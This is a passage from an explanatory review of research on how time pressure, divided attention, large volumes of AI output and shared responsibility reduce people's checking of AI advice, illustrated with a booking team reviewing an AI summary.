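Time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the AI's advice first, a significant increase (p = 0.008). Among people who answered before seeing it, the researchers describe the rise as marginal. They attribute the first result to anchoring, in which people start from the first information they see and adjust away from it. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner, so their answers end up closer to the AI's recommendation.

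Yet under time pressure, accuracy fell by only 3 points when people saw the AI's advice first, compared with 15 points when they had no AI. People followed the AI more often, including in the 60% of cases where it was right, and choosing a second-best medicine still earned half a point. In the reasoning experiment, the assistant was right only about half the time, and access to it did little to reduce the loss in accuracy. How well an AI limits the effect of time pressure depends largely on how good its advice is.

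### Accuracy against time

Under time pressure, people were about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's advice before or after answering, but they took 41 seconds per puzzle when they saw it first and 55 seconds when they answered first. At those speeds, a person who sees the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 21.7 points, at an accuracy of 0.74. A person who answers first would finish about 22 and earn about 16.6 points. Showing the advice first is clearly better if the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible.

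The faster procedure also produces more mistakes. The faster group would lose about 7.6 points to wrong or second-best prescriptions, and the slower group about 5.2. If a mistake did much more damage than leaving a patient waiting, the slower procedure could be better, even though the two had similar accuracy. Comparing only accuracy, or only the number of completed tasks, would not reveal this tradeoff.

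Differences in how much people overrelied on the AI were also fairly stable. The researchers divided participants into a half who overrelied more and a half who overrelied less. A person's half in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, with and without the timers. Need for cognition, the Big Five traits and people's ratings of their own performance under pressure, all measured beforehand by questionnaire, had at most marginal correlations with overreliance.

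The best procedure may therefore depend on the person. Some participants received a random mix of no advice, advice first and advice after their own answer. In an exploratory analysis of the timed participants in this group, those who overrelied on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. Those who overrelied less were about as accurate either way and faster with advice first. This result comes from a small part of the sample, so it would need to be tested in another experiment before anyone used it to assign people to procedures.

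The effects of time pressure also continued after the timer was removed. In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. People who began without a timer worked more slowly in that first block than in their later untimed block, which followed a timed one. Once they had learned to do the task quickly, they kept doing so. The booking team might read the first summary of the week in a rush and then read the next one just as quickly, even with the whole afternoon free.

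### Hurrying compared with losing money

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared two kinds of pressure, a time limit and the threat of losing money. Their 302 participants did much the same hotel-review task as in the experiment described earlier, answering before and after they saw a support vector machine's advice. The advice was again wrong half the time.

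Every participant went through three conditions in random order, with eight reviews in each. In one, they earned $0.50 for each correct answer. In another, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. In the remaining one, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw the advice alone, another saw the influential words highlighted, and a third read a justification written by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT the verdict and asked it to explain why.

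The time limit had its largest effect on people who read ChatGPT's justifications. Their rates of switching to right advice (RAIR) and holding firm against wrong advice (RSR) both fell significantly (p < 0.01 for each). Both rates also fell among people who saw highlighted words. These declines mean that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Haduong and Smith suggest that stress led people to rely more on the AI, and one participant reported going along with it in the timed cases, but greater reliance alone would have raised RAIR.

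The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. In the reasoning experiment with payment and feedback, accuracy had improved a great deal. One likely reason for the difference is that anyone can check the price of a bat and a ball with simple arithmetic, whereas people judge these hotel reviews with about 55% accuracy, close to guessing. Higher stakes give people a reason to check the AI's advice, but won't help much if they have no good way to check it. The participants judging hotel reviews also received no feedback after the practice questions, so they could not learn how often the AI was wrong.

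The 30-second limit should not have caused much trouble, since people in the other two conditions took about 30 seconds per review. With the timer running, people took about 20 seconds. Swaroop's participants also finished early, averaging 41 to 55 seconds on puzzles with a recommended time of 60, although they had a reason to hurry because they were trying to treat as many aliens as possible. In both cases, people left time unused that they could have spent checking. Some of the harm done by deadlines may come from feeling rushed, and a team could avoid some of that harm by looking at how much time is left.

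### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Limit | How often the AI was right | Effect of the limit on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | 30 seconds, enforced | About half the time | Little change, 74.6% to 72.3% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | 60 seconds, not enforced | 60% best, 20% second-best | Rise from 41% to 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | 60 seconds, then 20 to reconsider; not enforced | 60% best, 20% second-best | Marginal rise, 36% to 44% |
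| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | Half the time | Less resistance, especially with ChatGPT's justifications |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Shaw and Nave counted only questions on which people chose to consult the assistant, and without a time limit those people already followed three quarters of its wrong answers. This left less room for an increase than in the alien experiment, where everyone saw the advice and the starting rate was 41%. Shaw and Nave also enforced their time limit, so people who were too slow gave no answer, whereas slow people in the alien experiment still gave one, which could match the AI's.

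When people see the AI's answer probably matters as well. Swaroop and colleagues summarise *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), an experiment in which people answered before they saw the AI's advice. Having less time for the first answer didn't consistently make them rely on the AI more, but having less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually made them rely on it less.

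One possible explanation is that people under time pressure tend to stay with whatever answer they already have. If the AI's recommendation is on the screen from the start, they would stay with that. If they have already committed to their own answer, they would keep it whether the AI's advice is good or bad. If they have to open a chat and type a question, the deadline makes the AI's answer harder to get, and reliance may stay about the same. This would explain Cao's results and the rise in overreliance when advice comes first. It would not explain why Haduong and Smith's participants, who answered first, still became less able to resist wrong advice under the time limit. They may have given up their first answers easily because most were little better than guesses.

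Pasting the summary into the shared document at the start of a rushed meeting is therefore especially risky for the booking team, because the 2% would be the first figure anyone saw and nobody would have their own estimate to compare it with.

### When to open the chatbot

The experiments so far used short questions with one right answer. A team preparing a recommendation has to read and weigh several documents before writing it, and can choose when to use an AI system. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied both this timing and the deadline in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*.

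The 393 participants, recruited online, each played a city council member. A company that had contaminated the town's water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept, using seven documents that included a map, a leaked cost estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and a birthday interview with the company's founder. Some were untrustworthy or irrelevant. People in an untimed pilot had taken 20 minutes on average, so the researchers gave half the participants 10 minutes and the other half 30.

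Within each half, participants had a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time, or not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had access to all seven documents. An essay earned one point for each argument it made from a list of valid arguments prepared in advance, each reference to a document, and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness. It lost one point for each fabrication, writing error, or repeated argument. An LLM graded the essays. To check its grading, one of the researchers graded 100 essays by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed reasonably well.

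The table gives the average scores, adjusted for participants' earlier use of LLMs, attitudes to LLMs and confidence. One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. Recall is the number of documents whose main idea a person could summarise afterwards, with half points for partial answers. Source judgments are the share of documents that people rated correctly, averaged over relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Comprehension is the share of factual statements that people judged correctly.

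| | Chatbot first | Throughout | Chatbot last | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 minutes** | | | | |
| Essay score | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Valid arguments | 3.72 | 3.26 | 2.58 | 3.03 |
| One-sidedness | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| Recall | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Source judgments | 33.4% | 34.1% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Comprehension | 51.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| **30 minutes** | | | | |
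| Essay score | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Valid arguments | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| One-sidedness | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Recall | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Source judgments | 42.7% | 39.5% | 45.6% | 45.3% |
| Comprehension | 54.6% | 59.4% | 55.4% | 57.9% |

Essay scores were highest among people who had the chatbot from the start when the time limit was 10 minutes, and among people who started on their own when it was 30 minutes. The abstract says that access from the start improved performance under time pressure and impaired it when there was enough time, but the comparisons between individual groups only partly support this. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot first (p < 0.01) or throughout (p < 0.05) was significantly better than getting it last, but neither was significantly better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, essay scores did not differ significantly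 between any of the four groups, and the results section calls the lower scores with early access a trend.

In the experiment, the effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how much time people had (F(3, 381) = 6.39, p < 0.001). With an extra 20 minutes, people who got the chatbot last scored 3.91 points higher and people who never had it scored 3.01 points higher (p < 0.001 for both). The gain was 1.22 points for people who had it throughout (p < 0.05) and only 0.71 for people who had it first.

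People who started with the chatbot seem to have settled early on what it gave them. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies to its author. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started alone had about two more of these arguments (1.80 more if they got the chatbot last, 2.10 more if they never had it). People who had it first gained 0.28, and people who had it throughout gained 0.07. In the 30-minute sessions, the people who had the chatbot first and those who had it last both spent ten minutes with it and twenty without, so the difference between these two groups must come from the order of the work.

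With 30 minutes, people with constant access to a chatbot also went back to the documents less, opening an average of 2.42 while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without one. They remembered fewer of the documents afterwards (p < 0.05) and were worse at judging which sources to trust, with 34.0% correct compared with 44.3% (p < 0.05). People who had the chatbot first also recalled less, but this difference was only marginally significant. With 10 minutes, these differences in recall largely disappeared because nobody remembered much.

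With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late wrote about as many arguments as people without one, but their essays were less one-sided (p < 0.05), a benefit the essay scores don't reflect. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer before the chatbot became available, and then added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. With 10 minutes, late access helped little. It began with just over three minutes left, and 38% of those participants described making little or no use of the chatbot.

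These results don't show how well people catch an AI's mistakes under a deadline. In their tests and pilots, the researchers never found the chatbot misrepresenting a document or citing the wrong one, so participants could safely use its arguments to earn points quickly. If it had misreported 12% as 2%, the people with 10 minutes and early access might have written the fullest essays but also repeated the error most often. Those who reopened the documents while writing would have had more chances to find it. The study measures reasoning, recall and the use of sources with an accurate assistant, so a team would need to know how accurate its own assistant is before copying the procedure that scored best.

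Participants had to stay until the time ran out, so the fixed sessions also leave out one reason people use chatbots, which is to finish early. With the chatbot first and 10 minutes, participants scored 3.80, about two thirds of the best 30-minute average, in a third of the time. That could be good enough for a decision that matters little, but for the launch of the booking system, the team would probably want a better result and the better knowledge of the report that comes with it. If the team has time, the evidence favours reading the report first and then using the AI system to look for arguments the team has missed.

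### Deadlines that a group shares

Shaw and Nave, Swaroop and colleagues, Haduong and Smith, and Zhi and colleagues all tested people working alone. Zhi and colleagues based their method of setting the two time limits on a 1992 experiment by Karau and Kelly on groups with scarce or abundant time, but that experiment long predates AI assistants. For now, we can only infer how a shared deadline changes the way a group treats AI advice.

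A group, unlike an individual, can check while the work continues. If one member of the booking team opens the report while the other three carry on with the agenda, the check takes 5 minutes of one person's time. If all four wait for her, it takes 20 minutes of their combined time. If an error would lead to 60 minutes of rewriting, the check saves time on average when the chance of error is above 8.3% in the first case and 33% in the second. A team that assigns the check to one person at the start can therefore justify checking much more than a team that stops the meeting whenever someone has a doubt.

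A shared deadline also affects what happens after someone finds the error. A person working alone can correct a figure up to the last minute. A team member who finds the 12% two minutes before the vote has to interrupt, explain the discrepancy and ask the others to reconsider a conclusion they have already reached. Researchers studying individuals would record her as having caught the mistake, but the team might still approve the launch based on the 2%.

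## How divided attention and the volume of AI output affect checking

Even with an hour to spare before the vote, a member of the booking team may be taking minutes, listening to a colleague and reading the AI's summary all at once. Her attention can then fail in three ways. She may never open the trial report because she is writing down what someone just said. She may open it to the right table and look at the 12% without noticing that it differs from the summary's 2%. Or she may start comparing the two, stop to answer a question about training costs, and forget which figure she was checking.

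A log of opened documents would reveal the first of these failures but would record the second as a completed check. The two also need different remedies, because a link to the right page helps someone who would otherwise not look but does little for someone who already has the page open and is listening to somebody else.

### From watching machines to reading text

Psychologists studied this problem in automation long before chatbots. In research aimed at cockpit design, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people detect failures in an automated system they are monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They did worse when they had other work to do at the same time, a problem the researchers called complacency.

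*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports complacency among both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems, with attention central to both.

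The finding about competing tasks probably applies to generated text too, because comparing a summary with its source competes with other tasks for the person's attention. The finding that people do well when monitoring is their only task is harder to apply to text, because the wrong 2% looks like a correct figure, while an operator who knows a gauge's normal range can see a failure by looking at it. Participants in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments had no other task, and they still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for. If the team member didn't have to take minutes, she would have a better chance of catching the error, but she would still need a reason to doubt the figure.

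Unlike many alarms and gauges, text stays on the page, so the team member can miss the error during the meeting and still find it that evening, provided the team hasn't acted on it by then.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that also occur in summaries. Automation can give incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, or give no advice when it should, which exposes complacency. The 2% figure is incorrect advice, whereas a summary that left out failed bookings would be missing advice. Readers can find an omission only by thinking about what should be there, so divided attention may hide omissions even more than it hides wrong figures.

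### Adding a second task

Giving people a second task while they judge AI output is one way to test how well the automation research carries over. In *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Glinkowski (2026) set out to study this kind of distraction using simulated people. The language model GPT-5.5 played 159 young adults, who each judged whether ten AI-generated statements were true or false. A third of these personas had no other task. Another third first removed tags from a sentence, and the rest also rewrote the sentence in reverse word order and wrote out a series of numbers in words.

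Personas simulated by a language model judged statements with an average accuracy of 87% with no extra task, 84% with one and 80% with three. Only the three-task group differed significantly from the others. The seven-point drop does not show how much distraction would reduce people's accuracy, because giving a language model extra instructions in a prompt is different from having a person listen to a colleague while reading. All 53 personas in the three-task group gave exactly the same rating for how much load they felt, which 53 people would be very unlikely to do. In trial runs with a smaller model, the personas judged every statement correctly, whatever the load. The extra tasks also came before the judgment, not during it, so even with human participants the experiment would have measured the after-effects of other work more than divided attention.

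Glinkowski presents the thesis as exploratory and says that its results are not direct evidence about young adults. Glinkowski also notes that the evidence on divided attention comes mainly from tasks other than evaluating AI-generated information. A more direct test would have people follow a conversation while reading a mixture of right and wrong summaries, with the sources one click away. Researchers could record whether people opened the sources, noticed discrepancies, and also rejected more of the correct summaries. Overall accuracy, the measure in the thesis, would not separate these outcomes.

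### Talking, listening and judging notes

In a meeting, people have to follow the discussion, contribute to it and judge the AI's notes at the same time. In *MeetMap*, Chen, Yap and colleagues (2025) built a system for this setting and compared two ways of dividing the work. The system transcribes an online meeting, and GPT-4 turns what each speaker says into short notes, or nodes, labelled as a question, idea, pro or con. Anyone can double-click a node to see the words it was based on.

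In the first version, Human-Map, the AI stops there. The nodes appear in a side panel, and people drag them onto a shared canvas and draw the links between them. In the second version, AI-Map, the AI also arranges the nodes into small linked maps, one per topic, which people can edit. The researchers tested both versions on ten pairs of people from the University of Michigan. Each pair discussed three campus issues, one with each version and one with an ordinary setup of Zoom, a shared document and automatic summaries from Otter.ai, a commercial tool.

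People did more with the nodes in Human-Map, adding, moving and linking them during the conversation. Before placing a node, they had to read it and decide what it meant, and six of the 20 said being responsible for the map made them more critical of what the AI had written. In AI-Map, people edited and deleted more of what the AI had produced and opened the original transcript more often. But only two people pointed out inaccurate content in AI-Map's nodes. The researchers describe the inaccuracies in the two versions as similar. Most people tolerated the mistakes, including one who said AI-Map only needed a scan and added, "I don't mind some errors".

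People can open the evidence more often and still accept more errors. Someone looking at a finished map may open the transcript just to work out what a node means, while someone who arranged the node herself already knows. Counting opened transcripts would therefore make the AI-Map users look like the more careful checkers.

AI-Map users also tended to put off editing until after the discussion. They couldn't predict when the next map would appear or which nodes it would use, so one participant hesitated to change anything during the conversation. Postponing the check makes sense if the pair comes back to it, but if they decide at the end of the call, an error on the map can influence the decision before anyone corrects it.

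Fourteen of the 20 participants also said they understood and remembered the discussion better after building the map themselves in Human-Map, while five said the discussion was harder to recall with AI-Map. Human-Map required more dragging and linking, but ratings of overall workload did not differ reliably between the three setups. With ten pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

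A wrong node could also help the conversation. One participant saw that the AI had labelled a point as a con when she thought it was a benefit, and asked her partner whether they had misunderstood each other. Several people found it easier to correct the AI's nodes than a partner's notes, because nobody felt attacked.

The researchers planted no errors, so MeetMap doesn't provide an overreliance rate for either version. Its users could also check many of the nodes from memory, because the nodes summarised things they had said or heard a minute earlier. The booking team can't check a table from memory when it's in a forty-page report they haven't read.

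### A display to overlook or a question that interrupts

An AI system in a meeting can show information at the side of the screen for people to look at when they like, or it can interrupt the conversation and require an answer. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in a study of 15 employees of a global technology company. Both used GPT-4 to judge whether a meeting was keeping to its purpose. The ambient display continuously showed the topics under discussion, the goals the AI had inferred, and coloured bands connecting them. The interrupting version asked a question when no goal had emerged in the first five minutes or when the conversation seemed to have drifted, and the group then voted on whether to discuss it.

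Each employee watched selected parts of a recording of one of their own meetings, with the AI reacting to it, and told an interviewer how they would have responded. They did not use either version in a live meeting. The counts below include only people who described each reaction, so others may have had the same reaction without mentioning it.

| | Ambient display | Interrupting question |
|---|---|---|
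| First reaction | 10 of 15 began by interpreting the goals the AI had listed | 13 of 15 asked what the meeting was trying to achieve |
| Effect on attention | 6 described overlooking or ignoring it | 4 found it intrusive, and 5 felt pressure to respond and a need for time to refocus |
| Response to AI errors | 6 first accepted the AI's goals as accurate, then found discrepancies | 6 were sensitive to irrelevant or badly timed questions |

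The six people who accepted the AI's goals show that someone can read AI output without processing it. They judged the list correct, although it described a meeting they had attended, and found the discrepancies only when the interviewer asked further questions. In a real meeting, nobody would have asked those questions and the six would also have been talking, so the replay probably made the display easier to evaluate than usual.

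The interrupting question got people to think about the goals for themselves, but it took attention they needed for the meeting. Chen and colleagues did not time the interruptions, so the only evidence of how disruptive they were is what people said. The total time lost would grow with the size of the group. The recorded meetings had between 2 and 24 people, so a question that took one minute to deal with would use 2 minutes of combined working time in the smallest and 24 in the largest, not counting the time people needed to return to the discussion. Delay made the interruptions more disruptive. One participant said the AI would have asked about the goal just after the group had settled it.

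The two versions differed in content as well as in how strongly they drew attention. The display gave people the AI's conclusions, while the question mostly left them to reach their own. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. A quiet question at the side of the screen might have prompted more thought than a loud announcement of the AI's conclusions, even if the announcement had interrupted everyone.

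The comparison suggests that the booking team could easily miss a small warning beside the summary during a busy discussion, while a pop-up about every figure would interrupt the meeting too often. A single question about the failure rate shortly before the vote would be much less disruptive, and the team could still act on the answer.

### When reviewers receive more than they can read

People with only one task can also run out of attention if AI produces more material than they can read. Software companies keep unusually good records of who reviewed each change to shared code and whether the reviewer wrote anything. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it.

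In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of AI coding tools, mainly Cursor at first and mainly Claude Code later. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company labelled about 90% of the pull requests at the end of the period as AI-authored.

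The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
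|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| AI review, with or without human review | 19 | 260 |

People commented on 65 pull requests, up from 39, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about the same number as in early 2025. This matches the records of the typical reviewer, who commented on about three a month throughout while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the additional work mostly got a quick approval or no human review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

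A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may still have read it carefully. She may have found nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the points she would have made. Part of the fall in human review was also deliberate. Late in the period, the company started sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, having decided that nobody needed to look at them.

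Reviewers also didn't scrutinize code less just because an AI had written it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Attention per pull request fell because there were so many pull requests.

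Results from other projects are more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it examined received more comments on average than human ones, although all five agents' pull requests were merged faster. Both findings can be true, because a few long discussions can raise the average while many changes get no review. Projects also give AI different kinds of work, and a small, well-defined change needs less discussion than a new feature.

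### Why flat revert rates prove little

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverted, or undone with another pull request, fell slightly. Developers can revert a merged change that causes trouble, so reverts should have become more common if reviewers had started letting through many more serious mistakes. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a new feature there.

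He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is reasonable. It doesn't show that people were still reviewing carefully, because they revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace the problem to that change and choose to fix it by undoing the change.

Suppose 100 changes contain six errors that would crash the system and six that would quietly produce wrong figures. Careful human reviewers catch four of each kind, so two crashes lead to two reverts and two quiet errors stay in the code. The company then replaces these reviewers with an automated one that catches four of the crashing errors but only one of the quiet ones. The revert rate is still two per 100 changes, so anyone watching only that rate would miss that the number of quiet errors left in the code has risen from two to five.

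Developers can also repair a faulty change without reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Some of these fixes may have repaired new AI-written mistakes, and others may have cleared a backlog of old ones. He and colleagues had no records of the underlying problems that could distinguish the two. The revert rate can also look too low when the number of changes is growing quickly, because this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes.

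A more favourable explanation fits the flat rate equally well. The AI tools may have written good code, or the AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch. In either case, the company saved a lot of reading with little loss of quality. It could find out by asking experienced developers to closely review a random sample of the changes that no person read and count the errors.

### Supervising several agents

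A person who supervises several AI agents has to deal with both volume and task switching. Suppose each agent finishes a piece of work every 20 minutes and each piece takes 5 minutes to check. One person who does nothing else can keep up with four agents. If she also needs 2 minutes each time to remember what that agent was doing and why, three agents require 21 minutes of her time every 20 minutes. With eight agents, she can check at most about 36% of their work.

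If she skips rebuilding the context to save time, the third failure of attention returns, and she may approve a change that looks fine alone but contradicts what another agent did half an hour earlier.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some evidence on heavy users of agents. It analysed code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, a share that stayed steady from 2024 onwards. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people accounted for much of it.

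The analysis has a separate category for "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests had a human review in the later period. Their agents can't account for the whole difference from 80%, because these people, or the projects they work on, already had less review than others before agentic tools were in use. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell to about 40%, a smaller drop of around 10 points.

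These records concern review by a colleague, so they can't show how closely operators read their own agents' work. An operator might inspect every change before submitting it, or submit dozens unread. If the operator and the colleague each rely on the other to check, a formal review may add little.

Too much output can also lead people to ignore correct AI output. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, discuss operators who must review a stream of AI-generated security alerts and the reasoning behind them. They cite a 2023 report by the company Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false alarms. That leaves about 760 real alerts a day. If the teams chose at random which alerts to handle, they would miss about 510 of the real ones. In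 practice they learn which types are usually false and stop reading those, which saves time but means they miss any real alerts of those types.

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of items a person sees based on how busy they are. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors nearly a thousand connected devices. The system would estimate her workload from information the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. When she is busy, it would handle more low-risk alerts automatically and, for some others, show her only the riskiest step. When she has time, she would examine whole chains of reasoning.

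People are often busiest when a mistake would do the most damage. The submarine's crew has the least attention to spare in crowded waters, where an intrusion would also be hardest to recover from. Similarly, the booking team has the most AI summaries to read in the week before the launch. The proposed system therefore estimates the danger separately from the workload, and would show the technician more alerts when an attack is more likely, even if she is busy.

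Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works, and Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such records can predict when people review badly, a hypothesis. They also warn that handling more alerts automatically could teach the technician to approve the rest without thinking, so they would keep a record of every hidden alert and regularly require her to review a sample. Those reviews would take some of the attention the system is meant to save, but without them nobody would know what it had hidden.

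## Why two checkers may catch no more errors than one

Teams often have a second person check work in case the first misses something. Suppose a careful member of the booking team catches 60% of the errors in AI summaries. If a colleague also catches 60%, and the two miss errors independently, the colleague will find 60% of the errors the first reader missed, and together they will catch 84%. But if each reads less carefully because the other is also checking, and each catches only 40%, together they will catch 64%, barely more than one careful reader would alone.

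Colleagues may also miss the same errors. Suppose a quarter of the errors involve a technical term that neither colleague understands, and each catches 80% of the rest. Each then catches 60% of all errors, but together they catch 72%, instead of the 84% they would catch if their misses were unrelated. If sharing the job also lowers each person's overall rate from 60% to 40%, the pair catches about 59%, slightly less than one careful person working alone.

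Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it. People can do this without being lazy. Suppose the summary has a 20% chance of error, and each 5-minute check catches 60% of errors, saving 60 minutes of rewriting when it catches one. The first check saves 7.2 minutes on average (0.20 × 0.60 × 60), so it is worthwhile. It leaves an 8% chance of error, so a second check saves only 2.9 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes it takes. Either member can therefore reasonably leave the job to the other, but if both do, nobody checks and the chance of error stays at 20%.

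### Watching the same machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant, and monitored an automated system that reported the state of one reaction chamber after another. To verify a report, they had to open two of the raw readings behind it.

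Some participants worked alone. Others were told that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers and that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| Pair, counting reports that either member checked | 125.0 | 87% |

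People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer reports than people working alone (p = 0.03), and whether they had a partner accounted for about 13% of the variation between participants. Pairs still covered more reports than single operators, but not significantly more (p = 0.18). The abstract's conclusion that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person is stronger than the data allow, since an experiment with so few pairs could easily have missed a modest benefit.

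If both partners had checked as often as people working alone and had chosen reports independently, they would have covered about 95% of the reports. Instead, each pair made about 169 checks to cover 125 reports, so about 44 checks repeated the partner's work.

The gap in checking between people working alone and people with partners also widened during the session, as those working alone checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. The pairs' advantage over people working alone was clear in the first eight minutes and then mostly disappeared. A short trial could therefore make double checking look more useful than it would be after a month.

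The automation in that experiment never failed, so there were no errors to miss. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that included failures. People whose work counted only towards a team result again checked less, and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, they performed no better than a single person.

A 25% drop doesn't fully explain that result. If a person alone found 60% of failures and each partner found 45%, two partners who missed failures independently would together still find about 70%. Partners may have missed many of the same failures, or the gain may have been too small for the experiments to detect.

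Another group in the 2018 experiments also worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance. Individually, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they outperformed single operators. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to improve their checking.

### Checking after someone else

Documents usually pass from one reader to the next, so the second checker may know what the first one found. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey published experiments in which two people inspected chemical products in turn. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), second inspectors who learned from experience that the first made almost no mistakes checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

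The explanation was that people in second place could see how well their partner was doing, so their own effort seemed to add little. If so, hiding the first verdict should help, because the second inspector would have no record of good work to rely on. Researchers who study medication errors similarly distinguish independent double checks from "primed" ones, in which the first checker shares information that can bias the second. *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a summary by the consultancy Human Reliability, reports that priming can reduce error detection. It also cites a 2020 systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces medication errors compared with single checking.

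In *Lean back or lean in?*, the first checker was a robot. The 42 participants, all students, looked for defects in 320 blurred images of circuit boards by moving a small window that brought part of the image into focus. Some worked alone, while others received images on which a robotic arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The researchers had actually set the marks, which were perfect for the first 240 images but left out 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

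People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for people working after the robot. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, searched for about as long, and rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. The people working after the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them, like the team member who has the 12% on her screen and doesn't see that it differs from the summary.

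The evidence is fairly weak. It rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, since the test statistic corresponds to a two-sided value of about 0.07. The robot's marks might have drawn people's eyes away from unmarked defects, or people might have come to expect no mistakes after seeing 240 perfectly marked images. Neither explanation requires a feeling of shared responsibility, so the result may be due as much to complacency about automation as to social loafing.

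The person and the robot together still did better than a person alone. In the last 80 images, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects, and its partner found an average of 3.3 more. Together they found 93%, assuming people left the robot's correct marks in place, while people working alone found about 80%. A less attentive second checker can still be worth having if the first one is good.

### Two-person crews and accountability

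Older aviation experiments compared crews with single operators. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 single operators. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and maps were always right.

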